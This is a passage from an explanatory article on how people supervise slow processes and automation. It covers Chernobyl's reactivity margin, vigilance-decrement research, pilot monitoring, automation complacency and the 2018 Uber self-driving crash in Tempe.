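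*Stock-flow failure can be explained by the task format*, however, reports that most participants solved such problems when they were described in words. The written list that did not help contained only numbers. Wording may help when it draws attention to the relation between the flows and the stock, but do little when it merely replaces a graph.

Practice can help too. In a study by Fu and Gonzalez, people who played the beer game repeatedly improved significantly. The kind of feedback also appears to matter. Earlier work with simulated software projects had found that simply seeing results did not improve decisions. In *Alternative Conceptions of Feedback in Dynamic Decision Environments*, participants managing such projects did best with "cognitive feedback", which helps people understand how the parts of a task relate to one another, and next best with advance guidance. In *Some Evidence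 for the Effectiveness of a Brief Error Management Training*, Hermida and Güss briefly taught people about 16 common errors before they tackled a simulated fire or ran a simulated company, and reported some benefit.

The studies suggest that people use a poor default method rather than having a fixed incapacity. Training may therefore help, but plant operators who have not had it get little chance to improve through practice. An operator may meet a particular slow failure only once in a career, whereas a player of the beer distribution game can go through a whole cycle in an afternoon and start again.

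### Chernobyl

Early on 26 April 1986, the crew of reactor 4 at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, prepared to test whether a slowing turbine could briefly power the cooling pumps. Their difficulties that night involved the xenon in the reactor's fuel, a stock that nobody could see.

A running reactor produces iodine-135, which decays into xenon-135 with a half-life of about 6.6 hours. Xenon absorbs neutrons and so slows the chain reaction. Some of the xenon decays, with a half-life of about nine hours, and neutrons destroy the rest. When operators reduce the power, the number of neutrons destroying xenon falls immediately, but the iodine already in the fuel keeps producing xenon at almost the old rate. The xenon therefore builds up for hours after the power has fallen, just as the tank's level rose while its inflow was falling.

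To keep the power up against the xenon, operators pull control rods, which also absorb neutrons, out of the core. The operating reactivity margin measures how much absorption they have left, in numbers of rods. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the rules required the chief engineer's permission to operate with fewer than 26 and a shutdown below 15. The chronology in the IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), a report by an advisory group of the International Atomic Energy Agency known as INSAG-7, gives these values:

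| Time | Situation | Margin (rods) |
|---|---|---|
| 25 April, 01:06 | The crew begins to reduce power | 31 |
| 07:10 | The reactor is at about half power | 13.2 |
| 15:20 | Still at half power, after the grid controller delays the test | 16.8 |
| 23:10 | The crew resumes the reduction | 26 |
| 26 April, 01:22:30 | The test is about to start | 8 |

The fall to 13.2 and the later recovery fit a build-up of xenon that gradually cleared. At 00:28, the power dropped without warning from about 500 megawatts to about 30, roughly 1% of full power, and xenon began to build up again. The crew withdrew more rods and managed to raise the power to 200 megawatts. The test plan called for 700, but they went ahead with the test.

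The test began at 01:23:04, and four of the eight pumps started to slow. With less water flowing, more of it boiled. In this reactor, under those conditions, extra steam increased the power, which made more steam. After 36 seconds an operator pressed the emergency shutdown button, which sent the control rods down into the core. But the rods had graphite sections at their lower ends, and as they moved down from their highest position, the graphite pushed water out of the bottom of the core and strengthened the reaction there. Alarms for a rapid power rise came on three seconds after the button was pressed, and the reactor was soon destroyed.

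The first international report on the Chernobyl accident, in 1986, relied on the Soviet account and blamed "a remarkable range of human errors and violations of operating rules" (quoted in Human Factors 101's *Chernobyl*, 2019). Dörner's psychological interpretation in *The Logic of Failure* dates from the same period. He thought the operators, a team of experts, made the same mistakes as his cold-store participants: they steered by the current power level and overshot, neglected delayed effects and side effects, and broke safety rules because they had got away with it before.

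INSAG-7 removed some of the evidence for this reading. No rule banned running the reactor below 700 megawatts. The chief engineer had authorised the crew to disconnect the emergency cooling system, and procedures allowed them to block an automatic shutdown that the 1986 report had said would have saved the reactor. The sudden drop in power may not have been an overshoot, although it looks like a textbook case. INSAG-7 cites reports that the control system was not working properly, but a Soviet commission whose findings it reprints says that an engineer was too slow to correct an imbalance.

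The crew also seem to have understood xenon better than Dörner's comparison implies. According to the IAEA report, the operator probably knew that xenon was reducing the margin, but likely did not know the margin's current value. The computer that calculated the margin was about 50 metres from the control desk, took 10 to 15 minutes for each result and had become unreliable that night. The eight-rod figure was calculated after the accident. At low power, the crew also had no working instruments inside the core, and controlling the reactor could take up to 1,000 adjustments an hour.

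Above all, nobody had told the operators what a low margin could cause, so even someone with perfect intuition about stocks and delays could have pressed the same button. The operators thought the limit was there to keep the power evenly spread through the core. Engineers had discovered the fault in the shutdown rods at another plant in 1983, and the chief designer had promised changes but never made them.

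INSAG-7 still called the operators' critical actions "most ill judged", because they had let the margin fall below the limit and had changed the test on the spot when they could not reach the planned power. Anatoly Dyatlov, the senior officer that night, rejected this criticism and blamed the design entirely in *How it was* (Dyatlov, 1991), but he had served four years in prison over the accident and had an obvious interest in the question. Salge and Milling (2006), in *Who is to blame, the operator or the designer?*, describe two stages of human failure, which fits the evidence better than blaming only the operators or only the design. The crew corrected the power, which they could see, by using up the margin, which they could not. Misjudging a delayed process may have contributed to that choice, but the designers had made the margin hard to see and dangerous to lose. After the accident,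 the Soviet authorities doubled the minimum margin to 30 rods and put a numerical display of it in the control rooms of the remaining reactors.

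## How well can people keep watch for rare faults?

Unlike the Chernobyl operators, who had too much to do, many supervisors have too little, because a reliable system can run for days before anything goes wrong. People watching for rare signals usually detect a smaller share of them as the watch goes on, which psychologists call the vigilance decrement. Researchers have reproduced it in laboratories many times since the 1940s, but they still disagree about its cause and how much it matters in real jobs.

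### Mackworth's clock

During the Second World War, radar operators in British aircraft searched the Bay of Biscay for German submarines. They were well trained and had good reason to try hard, but the National Academies' *Vigilance and Target Detection* recounts that they missed more submarines the longer they watched. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem.

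In *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, Shalev describes how Mackworth built a simple imitation of the job. A six-inch pointer moved round a plain white face in equal steps, one each second. Now and then it skipped a step, and the participant had to report the skip. Shalev gives 12 skips in 20 minutes and Gizmodo about 12 in half an hour, or roughly one skip every 100 to 150 steps. The longest watch lasted two hours.

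According to the National Academies, detection fell by about 10% after the first half-hour and then declined more slowly for the rest of the session. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of this research, redraws three early curves from different laboratories. In one, observers detected nearly 85% of signals at the start and about 75% by the end. In the other two, detection fell from around 70% to just above 50%. In all three, the share of signals missed at the start was larger than the later drop in detection.

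In other versions of the experiment, Mackworth gave participants a half-hour break after the first half-hour, and their performance recovered fully. A second group had to listen for a telephone while they watched, which made them worse overall. But when a phone message came after an hour urging them to try harder, their detection rose sharply. A third group had a second display showing an aircraft that entered a "danger zone" after an hour. Mackworth had told them to be on high alert at that point and to expect more signals, but this made no difference to their detection. The phone message both encouraged and interrupted people. The interruption may have been what helped, since the danger-zone warning also gave people a reason to concentrate but had no effect.

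The National Academies report that at least half of the loss in detection usually occurs within 15 minutes, and all of it within 20 to 35. Some tasks produce it faster. In one that Skinner and Giesbrecht recommend, people watch a stream of images, most shown for 0.8 seconds, and report the few shown for 1.12 seconds. Their detection drops within three minutes. These are group averages, though, and *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (2025), another recent review, points out that individuals rarely follow the smooth curve. An employer who sets shift lengths by the average curve will therefore misjudge many workers.

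### Lost sensitivity or a stricter criterion?

People may detect fewer faults because they have become less sensitive to them or because they have adopted a stricter criterion for reporting them. The false alarm rate helps distinguish these causes. A stricter criterion reduces both hits and false alarms, while lower sensitivity reduces hits, raises false alarms, or does both.

In separate studies published in 1963, Donald Broadbent and Margaret Gregory found that the criterion became stricter, while Jane Mackworth and M. M. Taylor found that sensitivity fell. The difference is partly explained by the event rate, which is how often the observer has to judge something, whether or not it is a signal. In 1965 Mackworth asked people to report occasional brighter flashes among ordinary ones. Their sensitivity fell when the flashes came quickly but not when they came slowly.

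In 1979, Raja Parasuraman tested how memory load and the rate of sounds affect vigilance. Participants heard either 15 or 30 sounds a minute. Some listened for a tone hidden in a burst of noise, so each sound contained all the information they needed. Others heard a tone every time and listened for one that was slightly louder, which meant comparing each tone with a remembered standard. Hits and false alarms fell over time in all four groups, as they would if participants became less willing to report a signal. Sensitivity, the ability to tell signals from other sounds, fell only in the group that heard sounds at the faster rate and had to compare them from memory.

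| Feature of the task | Usual change during a watch |
|---|---|
| Slow events | Stricter criterion, little or no loss of sensitivity |
| Fast events that the observer must compare from memory | Stricter criterion and lower sensitivity |
| Very rare signals | Strict criterion from early on, which tends to tighten further |

In 1995 Judi See and colleagues combined 138 conditions from 42 studies and found some loss of sensitivity in the great majority, including many where Parasuraman's scheme predicted none. In 2016 David Thomson and colleagues argued that much of this loss was an artefact of short or easy tasks, which produce too few false alarms for the formulas to distinguish lost sensitivity from a stricter criterion.

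Thomson's group tested this by asking people to pick out words for four-legged creatures. Some participants saw these words among words for everyday objects, which are hard to mistake for animals. Others also saw words for creatures without four legs, which appeared as often as the targets and drew more false alarms. When the researchers analysed only the responses to the two kinds of creature, the criterion still became stricter but sensitivity did not fall. Critics replied that the argument overlooked large parts of the literature, and *The vigilance decrement* agrees with them.

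A simpler possibility is that the observer stops looking for a while. Suppose supervisor A from the first section (d′ = 2.00, c = −0.50) now daydreams through a fifth of all readings and reports nothing during that time. The hit rate and the false-alarm rate both fall by a fifth, to 0.747 and 0.247. The formulas then give a d′ of 1.35 and a c of 0.01, as if A had become less sensitive and stricter, even though A still judges the readings they look at in the same way.

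In 2021 Jason McCarley and Yusuke Yamani separated the three by varying signal strength, since an observer who isn't looking will miss even an obvious signal. They found a stricter criterion, lower sensitivity and more lapses. According to *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, later studies using the same method confirmed only the stricter criterion and the lapses. The other 2025 review still calls it unwarranted to reject sensitivity loss in every kind of task, and recommends repeating the older comparisons with methods that avoid the artefact. For the supervisor of a slow process, a stricter criterion and lapses seem likelier problems than lower sensitivity. A sharper display would do little to help someone who has seen the reading and decided to wait, or who isn't looking at it.

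### When most alerts are false

When faults are rare, most of the alerts from even an excellent observer can be false. Suppose that one reading in 1,000 shows a fault, and that the observer reports 95% of faults and only 1% of normal readings. In 100,000 readings, the observer reports 95 of the 100 faults, but also 999 of the 99,900 normal readings. Only 95 of the 1,094 alerts are real, or about 9%. If one reading in ten showed a fault, about 91% of the same observer's alerts would be real.

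This observer has a d′ of 3.97, nearly twice that of supervisor A. Someone who cannot become more sensitive can raise the share of their alerts that are real only by being stricter about when to raise one. The table shows how many more faults they would then miss, assuming the standard model's two bell curves of equal width.

| Criterion | Faults reported, out of 100 | False alarms | Share of alerts that are real |
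|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 95 | 999 | 9% |
| Stricter | 81 | 100 | 45% |
| Fewest errors in total | 60 | 10 | 86% |

An observer who thought a miss and a false alarm equally bad would choose the last row, and would miss 40 of every 100 faults even when alert and careful. In a power station a miss may be far worse than a false alarm, which is a reason to be more lenient. But an operator who investigates about ten false alarms for every real fault has a daily incentive to be stricter.

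Experiments suggest that people respond to rarity in this way. In 1969 Alan Baddeley and Peter Colquhoun showed people a row of six discs every two seconds and asked them to report rows in which one disc was slightly larger. The share of such rows ranged from 2% to 36%. When these rows were rarer, people caught a smaller share of them and raised fewer false alarms. People also became more reluctant to report a row as the session went on, more so when such rows were rare, while their ability to tell the two kinds of row apart held steady.

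Angus Craig proposed in 1978 that observers at first overestimate how common signals are, then report fewer until their reports roughly match the true rate. His analysis of 30 published studies supported this. If he is right, some of the vigilance decrement comes from learning how rare faults are, and would occur even in an observer who was not tired. According to the National Academies, people who first train with frequent signals later do better than those who train with rare ones, whether the signals they then watch for are frequent or rare.

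### Why do observers stop looking?

Learning that faults are rare can explain why an observer demands more evidence, but it doesn't explain lapses of attention as easily. Resource theory holds that watching is hard work and uses up mental capacity faster than a person can restore it. Harder tasks should therefore produce a steeper decline, and several experiments have found that they do. Sleep loss, which should make people start with less capacity, also seems to worsen the decline. But Mackworth's telephone call is hard to reconcile with this theory, because a single message should not have restored capacity that an hour of watching had exhausted.

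In underload theories, by contrast, performance declines because the task is too dull to hold anyone's attention, so people respond mechanically or think about something else. If so, giving them more to do should help, and off-task thoughts should increase during the watch. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* supports both predictions, citing one experiment in which people did worse on a single task than on a dual task and another in which participants reported more off-task thoughts as time went on. But these theories don't easily explain why harder discriminations often make the decline steeper.

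Robert Kurzban and colleagues suggested in 2013 that performance declines because of a change in motivation, not because capacity runs out. They proposed that the mind keeps comparing the value of the present task with the value of whatever else it could be doing, usually without the person's awareness. During a long watch in which nothing happens, the alternatives become more attractive. If this is right, a reward should restore performance, and people should let their minds wander when it harms performance least. In a 2019 experiment by Leon Reteig and colleagues, a reward did improve detection, but only briefly. The improvement counts against exhaustion as the only cause, but its brevity suggests that motivation does not fully explain the decline. The prediction about timing has better support. Work led by Seli (2018) found that people adjust how much their minds wander in anticipation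 of changes in a task's demands.

A combination of these theories may be right. In a 2022 experiment, Fernando Luna and colleagues found a marked decline when the mental load was low or high, but none when it was moderate. A later study did not fully reproduce this result. *The vigilance decrement* describes a comparison in which jumping spiders' detection rate fell from about 57% to 40% over roughly 12 minutes, while people's fell from about 80% to 70%. Daydreaming is unlikely to explain the spiders' decline. Habituation, a weakening response to repeated stimuli, could explain it more simply and might contribute to the human decline.

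### Airline pilots on watch

In 1972 the crew of an Eastern Air Lines jet became absorbed in a landing-gear light that had failed to come on because of a burned-out bulb, and did not notice that they were descending into the Florida Everglades. Airlines responded by making one of the two pilots formally responsible for monitoring, with duties such as calling out when the aircraft approaches an assigned altitude.

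Casner and Schooler (2015), in *Vigilance impossible*, tested how well pilots monitor a flight. Sixteen working Boeing 747 pilots, with an average of nearly 18,000 flying hours, took the monitoring role in a full-motion simulator at NASA. Each had to call out nine altitudes over three flight segments. About every two minutes, an experimenter asked whether the pilot was thinking about the flight or something else, and noted whether the pilot was talking or working with the aircraft's systems.

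The pilots missed 35 of 142 callouts, or 25%, and only one pilot made all nine. But they did no worse on the last callout of a segment than on the first. Interruptions mattered much more. Pilots made 82% of the callouts that fell due while they were only monitoring, but 42% of those that fell due while they were busy with something else. This second group was 19% of the callouts but accounted for 15 of the 35 misses. Many of the interruptions were part of the job, such as answering air traffic control, and the pilots did not appear to try to keep them from overlapping with callouts.

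The pilots' minds wandered more when they had nothing else to do. They reported off-task thoughts in 43% of the checks made at those times, compared with 36% of checks overall. The monitoring role itself also seemed to increase mind-wandering. At the highest level of automation, both pilots were essentially watching the automation fly the plane, but participants reported off-task thoughts 41% of the time when assigned as "pilot monitoring" and 21% of the time when assigned as "pilot flying".

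Mind wandering did not always do harm. During the approach to the airport, pilots had 84% of their off-task thoughts in the long gaps between altitude assignments. They made 92% of the callouts that came just before they reported being off task, compared with 70% just before they reported being on task. During the earlier descent, which had few gaps, the pattern reversed, with 68% made before off-task reports and 91% before on-task reports. The groups were small, and one had only 13 callouts, but the timing fits the opportunity-cost account. Pilots' minds also began wandering immediately, rather than gradually over time. Casner and Schooler suggest that experienced pilots already know how seldom the task needs them, whereas laboratory volunteers have to learn this.

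The lack of a decline is weaker evidence than it looks. The segments averaged only 16.5 minutes, although Casner and Schooler reasonably reply that most of the laboratory decline happens within 15 minutes. But each point on their curve rests on about 47 callouts, so chance alone could produce a difference of some 17 percentage points between the first and last callouts. The study could easily have missed a fall as large as Mackworth's. The callouts were also routine events that the pilots knew were coming. Missing one is partly a failure to remember a planned action, so the results are weak evidence of how quickly the same pilots would notice an unexpected fault.

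The experiment shows that very experienced pilots miss many routine checks. Other duties cause a good share of the misses, and about a third of the misses have no identified cause. In an account by Leachman for the University of California, Casner called watching over a computer "a job for a robot, not a human being". The experiment does not support a conclusion that broad, because it did not compare the pilots with a machine.

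### From the clock to the road

The psychologist Peter Hancock has called the vigilance decrement "iatrogenic", the medical term for an illness caused by treatment. He argues that experimenters create it by forcing people to watch something dull in an artificial setting. Laboratory evidence gives his view some support, since the result can change when the display looks more like a control room. In the 1960s Jack Adams and colleagues gave people between 6 and 36 sources to watch at once. Performance hardly declined over several hours, although people missed signals throughout. But another study, with only three displays, found a decline from the first signal, so complexity alone does not protect people.

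Cabrall, Happee and de Winter (2016), in *From Mackworth's clock to the open road*, checked how closely research on drivers resembles the classic vigilance experiments. They used highly cited papers to list 18 features of the classic task, such as a lone observer, rare signals, frequent irrelevant events and a long duration. They then looked for these features in 69 tasks from 39 publications on driver vigilance. Some of these tasks used signals and responses from ordinary driving, and others added a separate detection task.

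| | Driving tasks | Added tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Classic features present, on average | 36% | 64% |
| Features the publication did not specify | 46% | 13% |
| Tasks with a stated signal rate | 21% | 80% |

Drivers may still be subject to the vigilance decrement despite these figures. Nearly half the features of the driving tasks are unknown, and without a signal rate we can't tell whether a driver was waiting for something rare. The work of Cabrall and colleagues shows that a percentage from Mackworth's clock is of little use for predicting what a driver will miss on a motorway. The added tasks are more like the clock, but detecting a signal unrelated to the road is different from noticing a hazard.

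More recent work does find declines in realistic settings. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* cites studies of automated driving in which people became worse at detecting critical events over time, and similar results from surveillance and military monitoring. Hancock's objection is therefore too strong if it means that the decline occurs only in laboratories. It is more persuasive as a warning about the size of the decline, which depends on what else people have to do, how often signals come and whether anyone can take a break.

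### Can training make attention reliable?

Sharpe and Tyndall (2025) argue in *The Sustained Attention Paradox* that perfect vigilance is impossible for humans, and that trying to achieve it through training or willpower is misguided. Their commentary contains no new data but draws on evidence that attention pulses several times a second, that brain networks keep shifting between the task and internal thought, and that chemical systems involved in attention also fluctuate. They add that lifeguards, including highly trained ones, become significantly worse at detecting drowning within ten minutes.

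Sharpe and Tyndall also discuss the obvious counterexamples. Elite soldiers can stay vigilant for longer than most people, and experienced meditators report less mind wandering. The drug modafinil reduces the decline in vigilance over time, and some training that gives people feedback on their own brain activity can too. Sharpe and Tyndall regard all of these as better management of limited attention, since even elite performers lapse.

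That is probably true, but it isn't enough to support their conclusion. Safety systems need people to notice a fault soon enough and often enough, not to pay perfect attention, so an improvement from 75% to 95% would matter a great deal. A lapse in attention of a fraction of a second also doesn't matter for a fault that stays on the display for a minute. The commentary doesn't point to one fixed human limit either. It cites ten minutes for lifeguards, but also work suggesting that industrial operators can manage up to 45 minutes before the decline becomes significant.

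There is direct evidence that practice can help. In 1981 Arthur Fisk and Walter Schneider trained people over several hundred trials until they could detect certain targets almost without effort. According to the National Academies, performance on those targets then stayed stable throughout the watch, while performance on tasks that still needed deliberate effort declined as usual. This training depends on seeing the same signal repeatedly, so it suits a lifeguard or a baggage screener better than a supervisor waiting for a fault that has never happened. For unfamiliar faults, Sharpe and Tyndall's pessimism is more reasonable, though nobody has shown that training cannot help with them.

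People also don't need perfect attention if they have several chances to notice a fault. If a supervisor notices a visible fault on half of all glances, and the glances are independent, the supervisor will catch it within five glances 97% of the time. But failures of attention are often not independent. In 2013, an airliner slowed to an unsafe speed and crashed at San Francisco. The speed was shown on an instrument directly in front of the three pilots in the cockpit, but none of them noticed in time.

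## Why do people stop checking automation that usually works?

The pilots who crashed at San Francisco thought the autothrottle was maintaining their speed, as it normally does, so they had a reason not to watch the speed themselves. But the autothrottle had gone into a mode in which it did not maintain speed. This problem is different from the vigilance decrement, because a person can be alert and busy and still not check something the machine usually takes care of.

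Relying on a machine can be a mistake or a sensible use of time:

- Automation complacency means checking an automated system less than its actual reliability and the stakes warrant. An example is a pilot who stops looking at the altimeter because the autopilot has held the altitude for hours.
- Automation bias means following an automated recommendation in place of one's own search for evidence. An example is a pilot who shuts down an engine because of a fire warning, without looking at the gauges that would have shown the warning to be false.
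- Justified trust means checking little because the machine is reliable enough, and a failure cheap enough, for that to make sense. Few people add up a restaurant bill again after using a calculator, and few should.

People can also rely on a machine too little. *Humans and Automation* calls over-reliance "misuse" and the neglect of useful automation "disuse". False alarms commonly cause disuse, often because designers set the alarm threshold without considering how rare the fault is. Urging operators to be more suspicious may therefore replace misuse with disuse.

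### The 1993 experiment

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence that complacency harms performance. Forty people used a flight simulation on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. They did a tracking task and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored the system for malfunctions. The routine missed some malfunctions, which the participants were supposed to catch.

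For some participants, the routine detected a constant share of malfunctions, either high or low. For others, the share alternated between high and low every ten minutes. The first group caught about 33% of the malfunctions that the routine missed, and the second group caught about 82%. The difference appeared after about 20 minutes.

Some people in the constant condition had consistently poor automation, so the group did not trust the automation simply because it performed well. People may see little reason to recheck a machine whose performance stays the same, while changes in performance remind them that it can get worse.

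Monitoring suffered only when people had other tasks to do. When monitoring was their only task, they detected malfunctions very efficiently, whether or not the automation's reliability varied, so they could evidently see the malfunctions when they looked. With three tasks, every look at the automated one took time from the other two, which gave much quicker feedback. A tracking error grows as soon as the operator stops tracking, but neglecting a task that the computer is handling usually has no visible effect.

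The result may not fully apply to a cockpit. Automation in an experiment has to fail fairly often for researchers to have missed failures to count. Real autopilots fail much less often, which gives pilots less practice at catching failures but also makes each check less likely to find one.

### Where the attention goes

Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the later evidence in 2010 and argued that complacency and automation bias overlap, with attention central to both. When manual tasks compete with an automated one, people shift their attention to the manual tasks. Complacency means checking the automated system's raw information too rarely, while automation bias means relying on the machine's advice in place of that information. Automation bias can lead people to miss a problem because no alert sounded (an omission error) or to act on wrong advice (a commission error). Some people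 look at the reading that contradicts the advice and still follow the advice, so attention here involves more than looking.

Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency in experts as well as novices, and simple practice did not remove it. Practising with a machine that nearly always works mostly teaches people that it is reliable. Automation bias also affected experts, novices and teams, and neither training nor instructions reliably prevented it.

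Training may work better when it includes failures of the automation. In 2008, Manzey and two colleagues had 24 people use a decision aid that diagnosed faults in a simulated process plant. Those who had experienced rare failures of the aid during training checked its later advice more thoroughly, though still not completely. The evidence that training does little is therefore stronger for general practice and warnings than for training in which people see the automation fail.

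The attention account explains why the 1993 effect disappeared when people had only one task. But it doesn't tell us whether moving attention away from a reliable machine is a mistake, since a person with three tasks has to neglect something.

### When a check is not worth making

A check pays for itself when

failure probability × chance of catching the failure × loss > cost of the check

Suppose a warehouse clerk uses software that places orders. One order in 1,000 is wrong, the clerk would catch 80% of wrong orders by checking, and an uncaught one takes the clerk 500 minutes to fix. Checking an order therefore saves an average of 0.001 × 0.8 × 500, or 0.4 minutes. If each check takes one minute, the clerk loses an average of 0.6 minutes per check. The clerk would save time overall by never checking, despite missing every wrong order.

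Checking would save more time than it takes if more than one order in 400 were wrong. It can also save time overall at the original failure rate if mistakes affect other people, for example if each wrong order also wastes 2,000 minutes of customers' time.

| Situation | Expected gain from a one-minute check |
|---|---|
| Only the clerk's loss counts | 0.4 minutes |
| Only the clerk's loss counts, and three orders in 1,000 are wrong | 1.2 minutes |
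| The customers' loss counts too | 2.0 minutes |
| The customers' loss counts too, but a bored clerk notices only 40% of wrong orders | 1.0 minute |

In the third row, each check still leaves the clerk 0.6 minutes worse off but everyone combined a minute better off. A clerk who skips it is acting reasonably in their own interest, but is complacent by the definition used here, which counts all the stakes. Telling such a clerk to be more careful is less likely to work than paying for the time or making the clerk share the customers' loss. The fourth row shows that inattentive checking weakens the reason to check, because a check that catches half as many errors is worth half as much.

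The clerk also has to guess the failure rate. If three orders in 1,000 were wrong, the clerk would still have about a 22% chance of seeing 500 correct ones in a row. A long run of success is therefore weak evidence that checking can stop, and someone who has stopped checking may not find out about the failures that would change their mind.

In 2000, the engineering psychologists Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki used this kind of reasoning to object to the idea of complacency as researchers had studied it. They argued that calling behaviour complacent is "to blame the operator for failure to detect signals" (quoted in Aerossurance's *Complacency*). Even someone who divides their attention perfectly will miss some failures that happen while they are looking elsewhere. To prove complacency, a researcher has to work out how often an ideal operator would check and then show that the real operator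 checked less. A 33% detection rate does not prove complacency on its own, because it does not show how much tracking or fuel management would have suffered if people had checked more.

*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* tries to supply the missing standard for a similar flight simulation. The model assigns a penalty to each way of dividing attention, and the way with the lowest penalty is the same however reliable the automation is. When the researchers applied the model to earlier data, people with constant, highly reliable automation had higher penalties than necessary. But their monitoring became more efficient over time, and the researchers concluded that complacency did not explain why it was poor.

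That conclusion is right if complacency means starting with good habits and letting them slip as trust grows. It is less convincing if complacency means checking too little, because people can improve and still check too little. The model's standard is also debatable. The clerk should check a less reliable system more often, but in the model reliability does not affect the best strategy. Whether an operator counts as complacent can therefore depend on the costs and rules the researcher builds in.

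### Drivers in partly automated cars

Partial automation has given many ordinary drivers a supervisor's job. The car steers and controls its speed in some conditions, but the driver has to keep watching and be ready to take over at any time. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) combined 41 studies, with 1,482 participants, that compared partially automated driving with manual driving. The table gives the average effects in standard deviations, where 0.2 is conventionally small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

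| Measure | Change under partial automation | Independent samples |
|---|---|---|
| Mental workload | No significant change (0.04 lower) | 26 |
| Looking away from the road and other driving-related areas | 0.51 more | 17 |
| Side activities, all studies | 0.28 more | 10 |
| Side activities, simulators | 0.76 more | 3 |
| Side activities, real roads | No significant change (0.11 more) | 7 |

The null result for workload is fairly informative because its 95% confidence interval, from 0.08 higher to 0.15 lower, excludes even a small average effect in either direction. However, the results differed by type of measure. Reaction-time tests suggested slightly more workload under automation, questionnaires tended to show less (p = 0.09), and bodily measures such as heart rate showed no clear difference.

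This doesn't fit easily with the idea that drivers look away because automation leaves them with too little to do. Vasta and Biondi suggest that bored drivers look around to bring their workload back to a comfortable level. If so, their workload would look unchanged because they had found something else to attend to. This explanation is possible, but it makes the theory hard to test with averages like these.

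The gaze result is the strongest of the three, since Vasta and Biondi found signs of publication bias in the studies of workload and side activities but not in those of gaze. Its meaning is less certain because the largest increase was in looks at the instrument panel (0.66), and some of these may have been checks on the automation. But drivers also looked more at other places off the road (0.40) and less at the road and mirrors (0.62), which is harder to explain as good supervision.

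The increase in side activities comes mainly from three simulator samples. Drivers may take more liberties in a simulator because they cannot hurt anyone there. But the null result on real roads may hide a difference between new and regular users. In one road study, automation made no overall difference, but drivers who already had experience with it did more side activities when it was on. In another, experienced users spent more time looking at an extra task. These results fit the view that complacency grows with experience, although people who choose to use such systems may already differ from other drivers.

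### A death in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), combines the car's data with video of the safety driver, whose job was to watch the road and take over in an emergency.

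| Seconds before impact | Automated system | Safety driver |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | Has not detected the pedestrian | Looks down |
| 5.6 | Detects her and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Classifies her as "other", then alternates between "vehicle" and "other" | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle, not in the car's path | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Calculates that a collision is imminent and suppresses braking for one second | Looking down |
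| About 1 | Still suppressing braking | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages | Starts to steer |

The car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph.

According to phone records, the driver was streaming a television show. During the 31.5 minutes that the car was moving on public roads, the driver spent 34% of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where the phone was. The longest look lasted 26.5 seconds, on the same road about 23 minutes before the crash. The driver told investigators that the car's tablet had been the distraction, but the tablet recorded no interaction in the last 19 minutes.

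The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the pedestrian or reduce the force of the impact. Investigators who visited the site at the same time of night could see much better than the car's camera, whose video shows her only from about two seconds before the collision.

The investigators called the long distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency". Calling it complacency implies that the operator should have checked more, which a rough calculation supports. Suppose the pedestrian, who was 49, had 30 years left to live, or about 15.8 million minutes. Suppose also that watching the road during a five-second emergency gives an 80% chance of preventing a death like hers, and that a minute spent watching counts as a minute of life lost. Watching is then worthwhile unless such emergencies arise in fewer than one in 150 million five-second stretches.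 That is about once in 24 years of non-stop driving, and a test system with known limitations could not justify that much trust.

The driver's own experience would have given little reason to expect an emergency. The driver had completed the 11-mile test loop 73 times in automated mode, and Uber's fleet had driven it about 50,000 times. If an emergency like this one came up once in 50,000 loops, a driver with 73 loops would have had about a 0.15% chance of having met one. Watching was also boring, and most of the risk of not watching fell on a stranger rather than the driver.

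This doesn't prove that the automation caused the phone use, since some people watch videos while driving ordinary cars. But a driver who looked down for 26.5 seconds in an ordinary car would probably have drifted out of the lane, and here nothing happened.

The software could not predict that the pedestrian would keep crossing. Its designers had not allowed for people crossing away from a crosswalk, and whenever the software reclassified an object, it discarded the record of that object's past positions. It therefore treated a person walking steadily across the road as a series of new objects, several of which seemed to be standing still.

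Uber had added the one-second suppression of braking because it worried that false alarms could make the car brake violently for no reason. In signal detection theory terms, it had set a strict criterion for emergency braking and relied on the driver to catch what the car missed. But the system did not alert the driver when the suppression began. And if maximum permitted braking could not prevent a collision, the system would not use it to make the collision less severe.

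The car, a Volvo, had its own collision warning and emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's system was on. The companies said the two systems' radars could interfere and the brakes could not prioritize between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movements. In the simulations, its emergency braking avoided hitting her in 17 variations and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three, although Volvo assumed the sensors worked perfectly.

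Uber cut the number of safety drivers in each car from two to one less than five months before the crash, according to Fortune (2019), while competitors such as Cruise used two. The unit running the tests had no standalone safety division and no formal safety plan. The NTSB found that removing the second driver gave the remaining driver more to do and took away a safeguard.

Uber also had a camera pointed at its drivers but rarely reviewed the recordings. It had never reprimanded this driver and had given the driver a performance award for the last quarter of 2017. The award was based on professionalism, collaboration and initiative, none of which directly measures whether someone is watching the road. After the crash, Uber restored the second operator and began to monitor drivers' attention in real time.

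The NTSB named the driver's failure to monitor as the "probable cause" and listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of drivers and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors. It also listed the pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. Visual Expert, a human factors website, calls this division "highly surprising", because the investigators accepted the evidence that people monitor automation poorly.

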